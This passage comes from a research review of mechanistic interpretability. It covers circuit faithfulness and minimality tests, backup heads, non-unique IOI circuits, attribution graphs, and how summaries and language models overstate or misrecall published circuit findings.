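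The IOI circuit contains something similar, because its negative name movers oppose its name movers. The 13-head circuit is a subset of the published 26-head circuit and has a smaller faithfulness gap (0.1 compared with 0.46). The published circuit is therefore not subset-minimal under any test that accepts a gap of 0.46, as 13 of its heads can be removed together.

The same numbers show why finding a minimal circuit is difficult. Hadad and colleagues prove that a greedy search like ACDC's finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. That condition fails for IOI. With a permitted gap of 0.3, for instance, the 13-head circuit is faithful, but adding the other 13 heads makes it unfaithful.

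Under some further assumptions, tests meet the condition if they require the circuit to match the model over continuous ranges of inputs and replacement values. Proving such a match is slow, and the experiments used small image classifiers.

Hadad and colleagues also describe an exact relationship between the components that preserve a behaviour and those whose removal prevents it. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit. If the faithfulness test meets the condition above, the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that contains at least one member of every blocking set. In the OR model, the only blocking set is {A, B}, so one head is enough for a circuit. In the AND model, {A} and {B} are each blocking sets, so a circuit needs both heads. The more redundant components a model has, the smaller a faithful circuit can be relative to the set that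 must be removed to stop the behaviour.

### Searching for parts that have backups

Redundancy also makes the parts hard to find, because a search that scores heads one at a time can miss them. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in two ways in *Slaying the Hydra*.

One approach is to stop backups from taking over. Suppose B is in a later layer than A and contributes nothing while A is working. If a researcher patches A, B switches on and the logit difference stays at 3. If the researcher also holds B at its normal value of zero, patching A lowers the logit difference to 0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call a component held fixed like this a witness. Since they don't know in advance which components are backups, they average over many randomly chosen sets of witnesses.

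This reverses the ranking of the main and backup name movers in the IOI circuit. Ordinary patching gave the backup name movers an effect of 0.74 and the main name movers only 0.14. With witnesses, the backups' effect was 0.60 and the main name movers' was 1.16, so the ranking matches the roles the heads play in the intact model.

Witnesses don't help with every kind of redundancy. If A and B are both active all the time and a later component needs only one of them, holding B at its normal value keeps the answer correct, so A still looks useless. The other part of the method, an algorithm called JuntaLearner, can handle this case because it patches several heads together. It draws sets of heads, measures the damage from patching each set, and learns to choose sets that do more damage. It starts with large sets and gradually shrinks them, which helps identify the heads responsible for the damage.

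Vaidyanathan and colleagues judge the results by necessity as well as faithfulness. Their necessity measure, called kill, is the drop in score from patching the circuit divided by the drop from patching all the heads. To avoid rewarding a circuit for general damage, they also calculate

$$\text{net} = \min(1, \text{kill}) - \text{average of } \max(0, \text{kill}_j),$$

where $\text{kill}_j$ is the damage that the same circuit's removal does to another task $j$. A circuit that disables everything equally gets a net score of about zero. This addresses the problem with GPT-2 small's first MLP layer, which would do well on a removal test for many tasks at once.

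The team compared search methods on five tasks in each of three models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B. The scores below are averages over circuits of different sizes, with more weight on small ones, and higher is better:

| Search method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
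| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Matryoshka Attribution searches for sufficient circuits by learning to preserve a behaviour while patching everything outside the circuit, whereas JuntaLearner searches for necessary ones. Matryoshka Attribution had the better faithfulness score in 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, but JuntaLearner had the better kill score in 12 and the better net score in 13. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that recovering a behaviour and selectively disabling it need not lead to the same circuit.

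On average, the new method did only slightly better than patching heads one at a time, even though patching them that way ignores interactions. The researchers had also chosen the new method's settings for each model based on scores on these same tasks. The new method was faster on Llama-3.1-8B, taking about 15 minutes on the slowest task instead of 97, but slower on the two smaller models.

The improvement came mainly from patching sets of heads. Holding all the eligible witnesses fixed lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On the third model, Qwen3-1.7B, it raised the net score but lowered the other two. In GPT-2 small, holding witnesses fixed had corrected the order of the IOI name movers, but it made the circuits worse across the set of tasks.

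## Whether passing the tests identifies one circuit

Calling a subgraph "the IOI circuit" implies that no other subgraph would do as well. Showing this requires comparing the circuit with others, but the tests described so far mostly examine one candidate at a time.

### Overlap with a circuit that people found earlier

The simplest comparison is with a published circuit. Conmy et al. and Syed et al. judged their search methods partly by how much of the circuits found by hand the methods recovered. This assumes that the published circuits are right and that a circuit sharing most of its parts with a correct one will behave like it.

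*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) tested the second assumption in GPT-2 small. Circuits found with EAP share most of their components with circuits found by hand, but they are not always faithful. On a task where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had about 1,000 edges. Unlike the other search methods, EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which is essential for this task. Missing a single edge can make a circuit unfaithful while hardly changing its overlap with a faithful one.

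For each of nine tasks, the researchers then took the smallest circuit they had found that was at least 85 percent faithful and ran it on the other eight tasks. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number of distinct parts in the two combined. Across all pairs, the correlation between node overlap and faithfulness on the other task was 0.86. Most of this correlation comes from the extremes, since circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed.

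Moderate node overlap was a poor predictor of whether one task's circuit would work on another task. One task asks for a category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") and another asks for a country ("Tirana, the capital of"). Their circuits had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both numbers. The category circuit was much larger, which may be why it worked on more tasks.

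These comparisons were between tasks, so they don't show whether one task can have several good circuits. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov thought many circuits might reach a given level of faithfulness, but that a circuit that was also complete "should be relatively unique".

### Comparing circuits with chance

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set out three properties of an ideal circuit: it performs like the model, the model can't do the task without it, and it has no redundant edges. They turned each property into a null hypothesis, which a statistical test assumes to be true until the data contradict it.

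For the first property, let $\Delta$ be the circuit's score minus the model's on a random prompt. The null hypothesis is

$$\left| P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < 0.1,$$

so the circuit should beat the model about as often as it falls short. For the second, they removed the circuit and checked whether the remaining network's scores were statistically independent of the full model's. For the third, they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing an edge from one of them. Removing any of the circuit's own edges should have a larger effect than removing more than 90 percent of these presumably useless ones.

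They tested six circuits: two from the tiny compiled transformers described earlier, the induction and docstring circuits from small transformers, and the IOI and greater-than circuits from GPT-2 small.

| Test | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Both compiled circuits | Induction, docstring, IOI, greater-than |
| Independence | Both compiled circuits, induction | Docstring, IOI, greater-than |
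| Minimality | Both compiled circuits, induction, docstring | IOI, greater-than |

The equivalence test rejects a circuit that always scores 0.01 above the model, but passes one that scores 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the other half. Because each null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, a circuit also passes whenever the data are too weak to reject that hypothesis. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a flawed circuit.

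They also found that the IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary. But about 20 percent of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the greater-than circuit's could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. Each task therefore has at least two circuits, one contained in the other, that are about equally faithful.

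Random circuits are also easy to outperform. A good alternative could be so rare that random sampling would never produce it, but a search designed to find one might.

### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) carried out such a search in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They used DiscoGP, the method described above that trains masks to pass several tests at once. After finding one circuit, they searched again with an extra penalty for reusing its edges. They set removed edges to zero and counted a prompt as correct if the right name got a higher probability than the wrong one.

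Two IOI circuits found in GPT-2 had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each identified the right name on every prompt, and removing either one left the model with an accuracy of about 46 percent. The circuits shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1 percent, though two random sets of these sizes would share even fewer, about 46. On eight other benchmark tasks, pairs of circuits had overlaps between 5 and 11 percent and accuracies between 91 and 100 percent.

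The searches found different circuits even without the penalty. In 20 IOI searches that differed only in their random starting point, the circuits averaged 987 edges, and only 20 edges appeared in all of them. With the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

Other search methods also gave varying results. Chen, Jin and colleagues changed the order in which ACDC tests heads within a layer, an order that has no meaning in the model. The resulting circuits had about 353 edges on average, and 174 edges appeared in every run. EAP returned different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed.

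These results contradict the expectation that faithful and complete circuits would be nearly unique, at least if both properties are measured by accuracy. Possible explanations are that the tests are too weak to reject bad circuits, that the model contains several mechanisms for the same task, or that the circuits are partial descriptions of one mechanism.

### Weak tests

Accuracy is an easy test to pass, and two circuits with no edges in common can both pass it. Suppose four edges contribute 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 to a logit difference of 3.0. The first and last add up to 1.5, as do the middle two, so either pair alone produces the right name. But the model uses all four edges, and each pair accounts for only half of the logit difference.

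Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that if the contributions of edges are roughly additive, a large model has so many possible subsets of edges that some with little overlap must produce nearly the same output. When the right answer has a clear lead, the small difference between their outputs doesn't change the prediction.

Their smallest circuit suggests how a subgraph can succeed in a way the model doesn't. They intersected many IOI circuits, searched within the result, and found a circuit with three edges and 86.7 percent accuracy. It is a single path from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 10.7, then to the output. In the full model, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit.

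The three-edge circuit probably works by counting how often each name appears. The head's queries and keys receive nothing from the prompt, so it should spread its attention evenly over the sentence and lower the logit of every word there. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the logit of "John" should fall more. If this is right, the circuit gets the answer from a head that normally lowers the correct answer's logit.

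Circuits were more alike when they had to reproduce more of the model's behavior. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from several random starts, using either a task-only loss or KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. For IOI, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6 percent with the task loss and 34 percent with KL divergence. The researchers attribute this apparent stability to edges that preserve the model's other predictions rather than perform the task.

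But KL divergence doesn't always identify the better of two circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits. They used KL divergence on 100 prompts to pick the more faithful circuit in each pair, then checked on 100 other prompts which one more often gave an acceptable answer. An acceptable answer was the full model's own answer for three tasks, and any valid year for greater-than. In both steps, edges outside the circuit carried values from other prompts.

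Across four tasks in pretrained models, the faithfulness score preferred the circuit with worse answers in a substantial minority of pairs:

| Search method | Pairs in which the score preferred the worse circuit | Average loss in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP, which trains masks | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

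The losses are small. With 100 test prompts, one or two percentage points is one or two prompts, so chance may explain some of the reversals. The errors were larger when the faithfulness test used zeros but the check on answers still used values from other prompts. Among circuits the researchers made by editing the published greater-than circuit, the worse circuit then scored higher in 53 percent of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

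Geng and colleagues argue that the test gives a circuit's components inputs they don't normally receive, because it replaces everything outside the circuit, and that this disrupts some circuits more than others. To check this, they chose 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts, and restored the full model's normal values on some of the edges outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking on both sets in 96 cases. They tried up to 50 combinations of edges per pair, so the result shows that the replaced values can decide the ranking, but not that they usually do.

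"Worse" here means the circuit gave wrong answers more often, not that its mechanism was wrong. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism.

A faithful circuit may also contain more than one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks and searched for a single circuit. One task was addition, and the other was to recall which object was in which box. The circuits contained 5 percent of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

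| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks don't work on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of its edges, 28 percent are in both separate circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the box circuit and 2 percent in neither. A researcher who believed the prompts formed one task would have no reason to suspect from the faithfulness scores that the mixed circuit combined circuits for two tasks.

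### Redundant models

GPT-2 small has some redundancy, since backup heads take over when the name movers are missing. Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that their result is different because their alternative circuits are already active when the model runs normally. But they tested each circuit with all other edges set to zero, and a component that contributes little in the full model might contribute much more under those conditions.

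Removing the first of the two large IOI circuits leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46 percent. The two circuits are therefore not simply spare copies of each other, unlike the heads in the earlier two-head model, where either head is enough and removing one does no damage. Either both circuits depend on some of the 96 edges they share, or edges outside both circuits interfere with the second one when the first is gone.

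The three-edge circuit is evidence for shared parts. When the researchers excluded its edges from the search, they could no longer find a circuit with accuracy above 80 percent for IOI as a whole. They could still find good circuits if they searched separately on prompts with each order of names, but that is a weaker requirement, because when "Mary" always comes first, a circuit can find the answer by its position without detecting which name is repeated.

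In the full model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy above 99 percent, while removing any two lowered it to about 31 percent. So no single edge is indispensable, as Chen, Jin and colleagues emphasise, but the edges still matter. Removing one edge already breaks the path that the three form, so the extra damage from removing a second must come from other paths that use the same edges.

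Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why different runs can return different circuits: the model may be redundant, the search method may be unstable, or the model may have more than one minimal subgraph that passes the test. They suggest removing several circuits in a targeted way to find out whether the model is redundant. If two circuits are alternatives, removing either should leave the behaviour mostly intact and removing both should destroy it.

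### One mechanism, several subgraphs

Different circuits may also capture the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model sees a random sequence such as "A B C D", then some other words, then "A B C", and has to predict "D". They divided words into four sets by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed set as a control. For each of the five sets, they ran ACDC on three separate samples of prompts in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

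The circuits varied a great deal. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, the average overlap was 0.39 between circuits for the same band and 0.37 between circuits for different bands. Only 21 to 27 percent of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. Yet in every model, a circuit found on one sample did about as well on another sample from the same band as on its own.

To test whether the differences between bands mattered, the researchers started with the core of edges shared by the circuits for all five sets, then added the edges specific to one band. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others, so the band-specific edges were almost equally useful everywhere. Adding the edges shared by three or four of the five sets closed at least 99 percent of the same accuracy gap, so two different groups of edges could complete the same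 core.

A control experiment showed that the method can detect real differences. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two tasks.

| | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Gain on other conditions, as a share of the gain on their own |
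|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, five Pythia models | 0.39–0.79 | 0.37–0.76 | 81–97% |
| Two rules, six small models | 0.79 | 0.21 | −6% |

This supports the view that several edges would often do equally well, and that which ones ACDC keeps depends on small differences in the data. But the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words were right on 92 percent of prompts with common words, while circuits for common words were right on only 72 percent of prompts with rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger, which may account for this.

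Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the model's internal state at the last word between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped state at least 94 percent of the time. The swaps worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed the answer. They show that the model represents the answer in the same way for all bands, but are weaker evidence of how it computed the answer. The study compared edges between whole heads and MLP layers, so it could have missed differences inside them.

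Changing the wording of prompts can have a larger effect than changing the frequency of the words. Rai, Geva and Yao wrote variants of four tasks, for example by using three people instead of two or single letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others, and counted a failure only if the loss of faithfulness was larger than sampling noise could explain. The table combines results from up to three models per task:

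| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |

For IOI in GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs worked in both directions. These failures suggest that "the IOI task" covers prompts that a model may handle differently. They are not evidence that one task has several equally good circuits, because each circuit fails on some of the prompts. When a pair works in only one direction, the mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other, or the two may partly overlap.

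Edge overlap again did little to distinguish these cases. The median was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for those that worked in one, and 0.45 for those that worked in neither.

Rai, Geva and Yao propose sorting prompts into groups before searching for a circuit, so that a single circuit doesn't have to cover different mechanisms. They grouped prompts by which edges seemed important for each one. For the seven pairs that had failed in both directions, this grouping mostly separated the two variants without using their labels. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

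### Consistency, specificity and the size of the nodes

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines whether circuits are consistent and specific, as they should be if they describe how a model does a particular task. A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter on different prompts for the task, and specific if removing it harms performance on that task more than on others. The study covers six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

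For each prompt, the researchers took the 10 percent of nodes with the highest scores, and defined the task's circuit as the nodes that appeared for at least half the prompts. They measured consistency as the share of each prompt's nodes that belonged to the task's circuit. For specificity, they set a circuit to zero and compared the loss of accuracy on its own task with the loss from removing other tasks' circuits. With EAP-IG, the results depended strongly on the choice of nodes:

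| Nodes | Consistency (median) | Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were therefore stable but hardly specific to the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Like GPT-2 small's first MLP layer, these layers can make a circuit look necessary for many tasks.

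The circuits also depended on the method used to find them, apparently more than on the task. For the same task, EAP-IG and another method, relevance patching, gave circuits of heads and MLP layers with an average overlap of 0.23, whereas the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

Smaller nodes don't obviously solve the problem. The study repeated the measurements in Gemma-2-2B with features from sparse autoencoders. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. The study calls this evidence preliminary.

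However, low consistency does not establish non-uniqueness. A prompt about Paris and one about Tokyo may need different features even if the model processes them in the same way, and each prompt could still have only one good circuit. To test uniqueness directly, one could repeat the search by Chen, Jin and colleagues with features as nodes, looking for two circuits that work equally well on the same prompts but share few edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues say it is an open question whether feature-level circuits are non-unique, as circuits of heads and MLP layers are.

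Even if each set of features allowed only one circuit, two teams with separately trained autoencoders might not be able to compare most of their circuits' edges, because the edges would connect different features.

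## How partial findings come to be read as full explanations

Most published circuits have passed some tests and failed others. Someone who first reads about a circuit in a glossary, an encyclopedia or a chatbot's answer may learn only that researchers found it.

### The IOI result after publication

In the abstract of the IOI paper, Wang and colleagues write that their tests support their explanation but also "point to remaining gaps in our understanding". Later they add that the circuit fails the hardest tests, and that they don't understand the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads or the role of the MLP layers. They also list checks they skipped for lack of time, such as examining the duplicate-token heads' weights to see whether these heads match identical tokens.

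The same paper's discussion opens with a stronger claim, that the researchers "isolated, understood and validated a set of attention heads". They also claim that the circuit implements a three-step algorithm: find all the names, remove any that are repeated, and output the one that is left. A reader could accurately quote either the caveats or these claims, so some of the confusion comes from the paper.

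Nanda's glossary lists IOI among "examples of well understood circuits", next to curve circuits and induction circuits. He knew the work, since Wang and colleagues thank him for feedback. The label is fair by comparison, because few circuits in language models had been studied as much. But Nanda gives only one example sentence for IOI, with no score or mention of gaps, and leaves further detail for later, so a newcomer could take "well understood" to mean that little remains to be explained.

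Nanda does state limits elsewhere. He calls "circuit" a "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined term" and explains that the IOI study is about why GPT-2 ranks one name above the other, not why it predicts a name at all. Readers have to connect these remarks to the list on their own.

Other texts also present the caveats separately from the IOI example. Barez and colleagues warn that components outside a circuit may handle edge cases or make a behaviour more robust, but they say this about circuits in general. The Northeastern course strictly defines a circuit as minimal and faithful, and teaches IOI under that definition. One online encyclopedia's article on neural network circuits leaves IOI out and defines a circuit as a subgraph that performs a specific, interpretable function.

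Summaries can also overstate what a method guarantees. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that algorithms such as ACDC find circuits that are approximately faithful, complete and minimal. But ACDC never tests completeness, and it kept only one of the two interchangeable heads in the earlier example.

### What language models recall about IOI

Many people now ask a language model for a summary instead of looking for one. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, asked two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, what they knew about the IOI circuit. Neither had access to the web. GPT-5's answer differed from the published account in several ways:

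| | Published account | GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Researchers at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley | Anthropic |
| How GPT-2 rules out "John" | It detects that the name is repeated | It uses grammatical cues, such as which name is near the main verb |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which change the name movers' queries | 7.6 and 7.9, which mainly lower the logit of "John" |
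| Head 10.7 | Lowers the logit of "Mary", the right answer | Lowers the logit of "John", the wrong answer |
| Heads 0.1 and 0.10 | Duplicate-token heads | Previous-token heads |
| MLP layers | Not investigated, though the model fails without them | A relatively minor role |

Several of these mistakes make the circuit look tidier than it is. In GPT-5's version, every head helps to produce the right answer, but head 10.7 actually works against it. GPT-5 also describes the MLP layers as minor, whereas Wang and colleagues left them for future work and never drew that conclusion. Its answer gives no score and mentions no unexplained parts. However, GPT-5 was asked for the heads, their roles and the steps of the computation, not for caveats.

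Claude did better. It credited the right authors, and 16 of the 18 roles it assigned to heads match the published ones. But in its notes before answering, it described the task backwards, treating the repeated name as the correct answer.

Haklay and colleagues were interested in recall because they had built an AI agent, also based on Claude Opus 4.1, to do this kind of research. They gave it the components of six published circuits and had it run experiments to work out what each one does. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the original researchers'. The agent did fairly well, but a match might only mean that the agent had recalled the paper.

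Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent was relying on memory by mixing the results of its experiments on IOI with randomly shuffled copies. Accuracy barely fell until the shuffled results made up more than 70 percent of the mixture, and then it fell substantially. They conclude that memory alone can't explain the agent's performance. At lower noise levels, the agent may have relied on memory or recovered the real pattern despite the noise.

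Haklay and colleagues also found that memorisation was easy to miss. Claude never mentioned recognising the task while running experiments, most of its explanations avoided the paper's terms, and its results were imperfect even though it could recite most of the circuit. On another task, it did not recognise the study but guessed an algorithm much like the published one. They therefore want anyone comparing an agent's results with published work to test for memorisation and lucky guesses. If a model repeats a circuit's published description, that is weak evidence that the description is correct.

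### Three ways to overstate a circuit

Some overstatements treat a result about one kind of prompt as a general ability. The three-step algorithm for "indirect object identification" finds the name that appears only once, although the task's name suggests a grammatical skill. In the study's 15 templates, that name is always the indirect object, so the templates can't distinguish finding the unrepeated name from finding the indirect object. When another sentence also repeats "Mary", GPT-2 makes many more mistakes, as described above.

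The agent made a similar leap about head 9.9, one of the name movers. It went beyond its starting examples, trying prompts with other verbs and with companies in place of people, and concluded that the head is a mechanism for "human recipient identification", specialised for human names in social situations. But Haklay and colleagues also list head 9.9 among the heads from an earlier study of how GPT-2 small completes acronyms, which the agent had not tried. Given the prompt "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE", the head helps copy the "O" of "Officer".

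Human researchers have also applied labels too broadly. An earlier study of IOI in Pythia-160M labelled head 2.6 a previous-token head. When Haklay and colleagues ran the model on 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. The label may still be right for IOI prompts, but it doesn't describe the head's behaviour in general.

Researchers can also easily go from locating components to claiming that they know the algorithm those components carry out. The agent's tasks included a published circuit in LLaMA-7B that tracks which object is in which box. The researchers who found it described 40 of its heads as "value fetchers", which attend to the correct object and copy it. Haklay and colleagues checked each head on 500 prompts and found that only 12 of the 40 attended most to the correct object on at least half of them. Head 24.5 did so on 17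 percent of prompts, and its output favoured a wrong object on 66 percent.

These heads may all matter for the task, and some may be useful only in combination. But the description "fetches the value" fits some heads much better than others. A faithfulness score wouldn't reveal this, because it doesn't depend on how the heads are described.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside the model, layer by layer. The IOI circuit's score of 87 percent is evidence of behavioural faithfulness. Evidence that the heads carry out the three steps has to come from other experiments, such as the ones that separated the position signal from the name signal.

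A high score can also give the impression that almost everything has been explained. The 87 percent score measures how much of GPT-2's logit difference the circuit reproduces, not how much of the model's computation it explains. If it measured the latter, the smaller circuit of 13 heads would explain more of the computation with half as many heads, since it comes within 3 percent of the model's logit difference. The score also leaves out the MLP layers, which stayed intact in both tests.

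Barez and colleagues describe how mistaking a partial finding for a full explanation could affect safety. A team might examine 30 percent of a model's computation and report that it found no circuit for deception, when one could still exist in the other 70 percent. Or a team might remove a deception circuit and declare the problem solved, only for a backup pathway to take over. Both cases are hypothetical, but the second is possible in principle, since the name movers in GPT-2 have backups.

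### Attribution graphs and their public summary

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They say near the beginning that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the examples in the paper are successes, and that even in those cases their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs describe a replacement model, and the published diagrams simplify the graphs further, partly through subjective choices. They call the examples existence proofs, meaning that each shows a mechanism operating in a certain context, which may or may not operate elsewhere.

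In one example, the model was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote a rhyming second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green" instead, the probabilities for the last word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. This is good evidence that the model had planned the rhyme in this poem.

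Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or their transcoder may have missed the relevant features.

The online encyclopedia article mentioned above lists five things the researchers "have concluded" about the model. The first four are that the model uses remarkably general abstractions, plans its future outputs, works backwards from longer-term goals, and has mechanisms that could underlie a simple form of metacognition. The fifth, that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model faithfully, is closer to a limitation. The article leaves out that the method worked on about a quarter of prompts, that planning appeared in half of the poems, and that the graphs come from a replacement model.

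The items on the encyclopedia's list are mostly quotations, not claims its editors invented. Lindsey and colleagues use equally general language in their introduction, writing that the model "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps". The editors kept the general statements but left out the paragraphs that limit them.

Summaries of single examples can lose details in the same way. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas and then for saying "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". But they also report a shortcut alongside this two-step reasoning, so saying that the model answers in two steps is true of this example but incomplete.

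Even the statement that experiments confirmed a graph can be misread. When the researchers altered a group of features, they held the activations before a chosen layer fixed at the altered values. Effects on features before that layer were therefore certain to match the direct effects in the graph, so this match is not evidence that the graph is correct. The researchers consider changes in the model's output the most important confirmation.

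### A complete account that needed revising

Researchers can mistake a partial explanation for a complete one even when they study very small networks and examine the weights. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on group operations. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the numbers 0 to 5 with addition that wraps around to 0 after 5. They found an algorithm that could work for any finite group, checked it against the networks' weights and outputs, and confirmed it with ablations. They wrote that they could "completely characterize the family of circuits and features" that networks learn for this task. Each network learned an arbitrary selection from that family.

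Their explanation used representation theory, which replaces each element with a matrix so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. For the numbers 0 to 5, the matrices can be rotations by multiples of 60 degrees. Adding 2 and 2 then means combining two rotations of 120 degrees, which gives 240 degrees, the rotation for 4.

According to Barez and colleagues, Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, the sets formed by shifting a smaller group. In the example, the even numbers and the odd numbers are cosets, and so are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. The sum of 2 and 2 must be even and belong to {1, 4}, so it is 4. Barez and colleagues also report that in 2025 Wilson Wu and colleagues found both explanations incomplete and proposed a broader one that covers them.

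In this small example, rotations and cosets both give the right answer for every pair of numbers, so no test of outputs could show which one a network uses. Barez and colleagues similarly conclude that, across the field, several explanations can fit all the evidence researchers have, even after extensive reverse engineering and intervention experiments. They recommend treating a mechanistic finding as the best current explanation.

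Summaries of this episode differ. Barez and colleagues call the first two explanations incomplete, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that the mechanisms proposed in those explanations are mutually inconsistent, which would mean they can't both be true of the same network. "Incomplete" seems the better description, since incomplete explanations can both be partly right and the newer explanation covers both.

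### What is known about newcomers

No published study seems to test what people believe after reading about a circuit. The argument that newcomers misread circuits relies on the wording of texts, newcomers' questions, and researchers' warnings.

The questions are weak evidence that people mistake partial findings for full explanations. The forum thread discussed earlier suggests confusion about the term "circuit", but its author also wanted examples that are "actually robust", which suggests some scepticism. Barez and colleagues call false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability, but their safety examples are hypothetical and they don't measure how often people draw the wrong conclusion.

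A fairly simple experiment could show one group of readers only the claim that IOI is well understood, and show another group the claim along with its scope and the unexplained parts. Both groups would then predict what GPT-2 does when a sentence repeats both names, or when researchers remove the name movers. The difference in their accuracy would show how much the missing caveats matter.

Many texts, including the IOI abstract and the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, state their limits. A short summary can't include every caveat, and a glossary entry with all of them would be less useful as an introduction.

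A partial finding can be valuable without being described as complete. The IOI study did not explain everything GPT-2 does with names, but it revealed backup heads, which led other researchers to study how models compensate for damage. It also uncovered a type of prompt that makes the model fail. The paper compares such detailed, narrow studies to biologists' work on model organisms, which can teach things that are true of other species. Barez and colleagues add that partial understanding may be enough for many AI services if developers combine it with safeguards that don't depend on interpretability.

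### Would better reporting help?

Barez and colleagues want researchers to state what fraction of a model they examined. For instance, researchers could write that they found no deception circuit among the nodes and edges with the top 10 percent of attribution scores, rather than that none exists. This is much harder to misread, but the remaining 90 percent may be no less important, because a part can have a low score when other parts can do the same job.

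They also propose evaluating every method on five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, causal validity, stability and human interpretability. The first three cover many of the tests discussed in earlier sections.

Stability is useful for checking whether a result depends on its prompts. One of the measures compares the effect $s$ of ablating the same components on several paraphrases of a prompt:

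$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}.$$

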